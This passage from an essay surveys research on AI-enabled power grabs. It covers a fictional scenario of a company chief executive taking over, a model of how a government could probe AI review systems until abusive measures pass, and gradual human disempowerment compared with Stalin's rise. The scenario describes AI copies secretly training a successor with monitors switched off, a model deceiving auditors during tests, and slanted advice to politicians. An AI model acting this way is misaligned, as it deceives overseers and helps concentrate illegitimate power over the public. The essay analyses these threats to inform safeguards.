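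In April 2025 Forethought said that all of this required AI far more capable than existed then. Models have improved greatly since, but no government has replaced its staff with them, so the third step has not been tested in practice.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, presents the argument as a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has handed most of its research to AI by July 2027, and its chief executive fears the government will push him aside. He has a private version of the company's model that refuses no request and keeps no logs. On the pretext of hunting for spies, he gets a few compliant employees to give him the access he lacks. With some monitors switched off, copies of the model secretly train its successor to serve him.

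In one scenario, the government steps in too late. The President creates an Oversight Committee that decides by vote, and the chief executive loses his special access. But the committee consults the new model, which talks the committee's more ambitious members out of seizing extra power. Rival companies demand an audit, and the model passes by behaving deceptively during their tests. It advises everyone in politics but gives slightly better advice to the chief executive and his allies. Eventually the chief executive replaces the President's advisers with people loyal to him, and the President stays in office without any real power.

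Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, the committee has the formal right to decide, but no member can check the model's work without using the model. The chief executive gains control of the staff first and of the people at the top later, as Stalin did.

The group's members put the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, on the condition that AI itself does not take over first. Someone who thinks an AI takeover has an even chance of happening should therefore halve these figures, to between 1 and 10 percent overall. They are guesses, and they exclude takeovers by a group of several people, which would raise the total. The scenario rests on four assumptions:

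- developers learn to give AI systems the goals they want;
- nobody can reliably check what goals a system has;
- one company and one country have a commanding lead;
- the head of that company wants power and takes the chance.

The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a developer who can't check a model's goals will find it hard to know whether he has instilled the right ones. The chief executive has the same problem, since he can't tell from the outside whether a model is serving him or using him until it can do without him. This uncertainty might deter a cautious plotter, but perhaps not a reckless one.

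Governments can do more about a single company's lead than about the other assumptions. Forethought recommends that they buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that no one person be allowed to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The AI Futures Project wants monitoring that covers every employee, including the head of the company, and wants no single person or AI system to fully understand how it works. It thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent this kind of takeover more easily than misalignment. Both groups' measures have to be in place before the leader wants to remove them.

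### Rules that a later government can learn

A new government may also inherit the AI systems its agencies use legally, by winning an election. A language model's output varies and can be hard to defend in court, so agencies use thresholds, tests and records to either pass a decision or flag it for a closer look. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) calls the line between passed and flagged decisions the "alignment surface". He argues that the same features that let honest overseers check decisions also let a later government learn exactly which decisions will pass without a closer look.

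A president might want to turn a regulator against his opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary agency, he has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or tell a newspaper. If the agency uses AI to review policies, he can submit one, see whether it passes, rewrite it and try again. Once he finds wording that passes, he may be able to use it elsewhere.

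Peterson's model gives each attempt a probability *ρ* of both passing review and doing serious damage to the checks on the government. The probability that the measure then lasts long enough to matter, before a court or legislature reverses it, is *ψ*. If the government makes *M* attempts at each of *N* points where AI handles decisions, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − *ρψ*)^(*MN*)

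Suppose *ρ* is 2 percent and *ψ* is 25 percent, so each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success. Ten attempts at each of 5 points give a 22 percent chance of at least one success. With 40 points the chance is 87 percent, even though nobody has weakened any rules. Limiting the government to two attempts at each of the 40 points would lower the chance to 33 percent, as would faster courts that let only 5 percent of harmful measures last. Peterson's other safeguard is to separate the people who run the review from those who carry out the policy. This lowers *ρ* because a test result then reveals less about what will work in practice.

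Standardized review also offers some protection, because it makes open lawbreaking easier to detect. Peterson assumes that the first steps towards standardization stop the most blatant abuses and that later steps add less and less protection. The total risk can then fall at first and rise later. The figures below illustrate this for a government already bent on abuse. Standardization, *s*, runs from 0 to 1. The chance that open abuse succeeds is ½(1 − *s*)², and the chance that abuse within the rules succeeds is 1 − e^(−*s*/2).

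| Standardization | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 12% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 31% | 33% |
| 1 | 0% | 39% | 39% |

In this example the safest point is a little over halfway, and a government can easily pass it by accident. As it sends more cases through AI review, it can leave fewer to human judgement, so a budget crisis that speeds up automation also forces it to standardize. Later governments may undo only part of this, because a larger system costs more to rebuild.

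Peterson has no data on real agencies, and the upturn in risk follows from his assumptions. He acknowledges that it could disappear if clearer rules shrink the gray area of the law fast enough. He also expects a weaker effect where AI only advises or where few people can see the test results. The idea could be tested after a change of government, when agencies with more automated procedures should show a larger share of contested measures that get through review.

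Organizations should treat records for outside overseers separately from feedback for insiders. Peterson finds that, in his model, better records for overseers always lower the risk, while more predictable approvals raise it. A court or a parliamentary committee should therefore be able to see how an agency reached a decision, but a minister's office should not be able to test a thousand drafts on the reviewer.

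### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody sought power and each AI system did what its designers wanted. The argument runs like this:

1. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
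2. As AI becomes cheaper and better at this work, competition pushes firms and states to use it, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. Institutions then have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content.
4. Elections and consumer choice continue, but they have less effect on what happens.
5. Losses in one area spread to others, for example when firms that have replaced their workers spend the profits on lobbying.

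A law passes through many officials before it affects anyone, and each of them can interpret it generously or refuse to apply it. Police and soldiers can refuse too. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI officials because, if the government can control them, they "do not form independent power bases". Obedient AI officials would solve Weber's problem of a staff that dominates its masters, but they would also replace people who sometimes protected the public from a ruler.

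The best real-world evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue or other outside income. Such governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, which makes them less responsive to everyone else. Norway is an exception, since it grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. It had firm democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, which suggests that the order of events matters and that countries could still protect themselves by acting early.

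One objection is that voters would notice and stop the process. They would keep the legal power to do so for a long time, and a gradual change leaves more time to react than a coup does. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another, so a country that used its laws to protect human work would face increasingly wealthy firms and rival states with cheaper armies. They suggest some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

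The argument is strongest if AI replaces nearly everyone. A state that still needs half its current staff has to keep those people and their families content. But as that number shrinks, the state has fewer people to please, and the last ones it needs might be a small group with interests quite unlike the public's.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, accurate information about what is happening. People can lose this ability without any AI system gaining it. For example, if an association's AI-written minutes are often wrong, its members may vote for things that never happen, even though nobody has taken over the association. The paper concludes that AI far below superhuman level can already cause this kind of loss.

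### The conditions that block capture, and the limits of the Stalin comparison

AI staff would affect the things that defeated or restrained human administrators in different ways, depending on who directs them.

| What restrained human administrators | A leader with loyal AI staff | An AI system with its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| A court outside the captor's control | Can rule against him, but he needs fewer people to defy it | Can order the system's removal, and the system has no legal standing to resist |
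| Officials who could desert him, as Khrushchev's did in 1964 | Disappear as AI replaces them | Have little reason to support it in the first place |
| Opponents with an organization of their own | Can compete if they can buy equally good AI elsewhere | Can check its work with AI from another maker |
| Members free to leave | Can leave a firm or club, but seldom a state | Can take the organization's work to another supplier if somebody still knows how to do it |

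The second row makes the greatest difference, because most of the fallen dictators in Svolik's count lost power to insiders. A ruler whose officials were mostly AI would have fewer insiders to fear, but he would have to worry about anyone who could retrain the AI.

The comparison with Stalin holds for how control could build up. The Secretariat gained influence through routine work that the party had sensible reasons to centralize, and organizations have similar reasons to hand work to AI. Stalin's colleagues also put up with his office while it helped them against Trotsky, just as a manager may not ask how much her software decides as long as she likes the results.

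The comparison with Stalin breaks down over why he kept his post. The provincial secretaries who supported him, whatever their motives, had something to lose and could send delegates to a congress. An AI system that shapes hiring creates no such group, because the people it favors don't know they owe it anything and have no vote on whether to keep it. Stalin's career is therefore a poor guide to how an AI system with its own aims could entrench itself.

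The comparison with Stalin understates what a leader could do with AI staff. Stalin depended on officials who had their own interests, which loyal AI staff would not have. A president who used such staff to capture a government could start with fewer allies than Stalin had in 1922, if he could first get the systems installed and trained to obey him.

In gradual disempowerment, nobody sets out to take power as Stalin did. Michels's German Social Democrats are a closer match, since nobody had planned for the party's officials to become powerful. But the party still depended on its members for dues and votes, while Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that would no longer need people's money.
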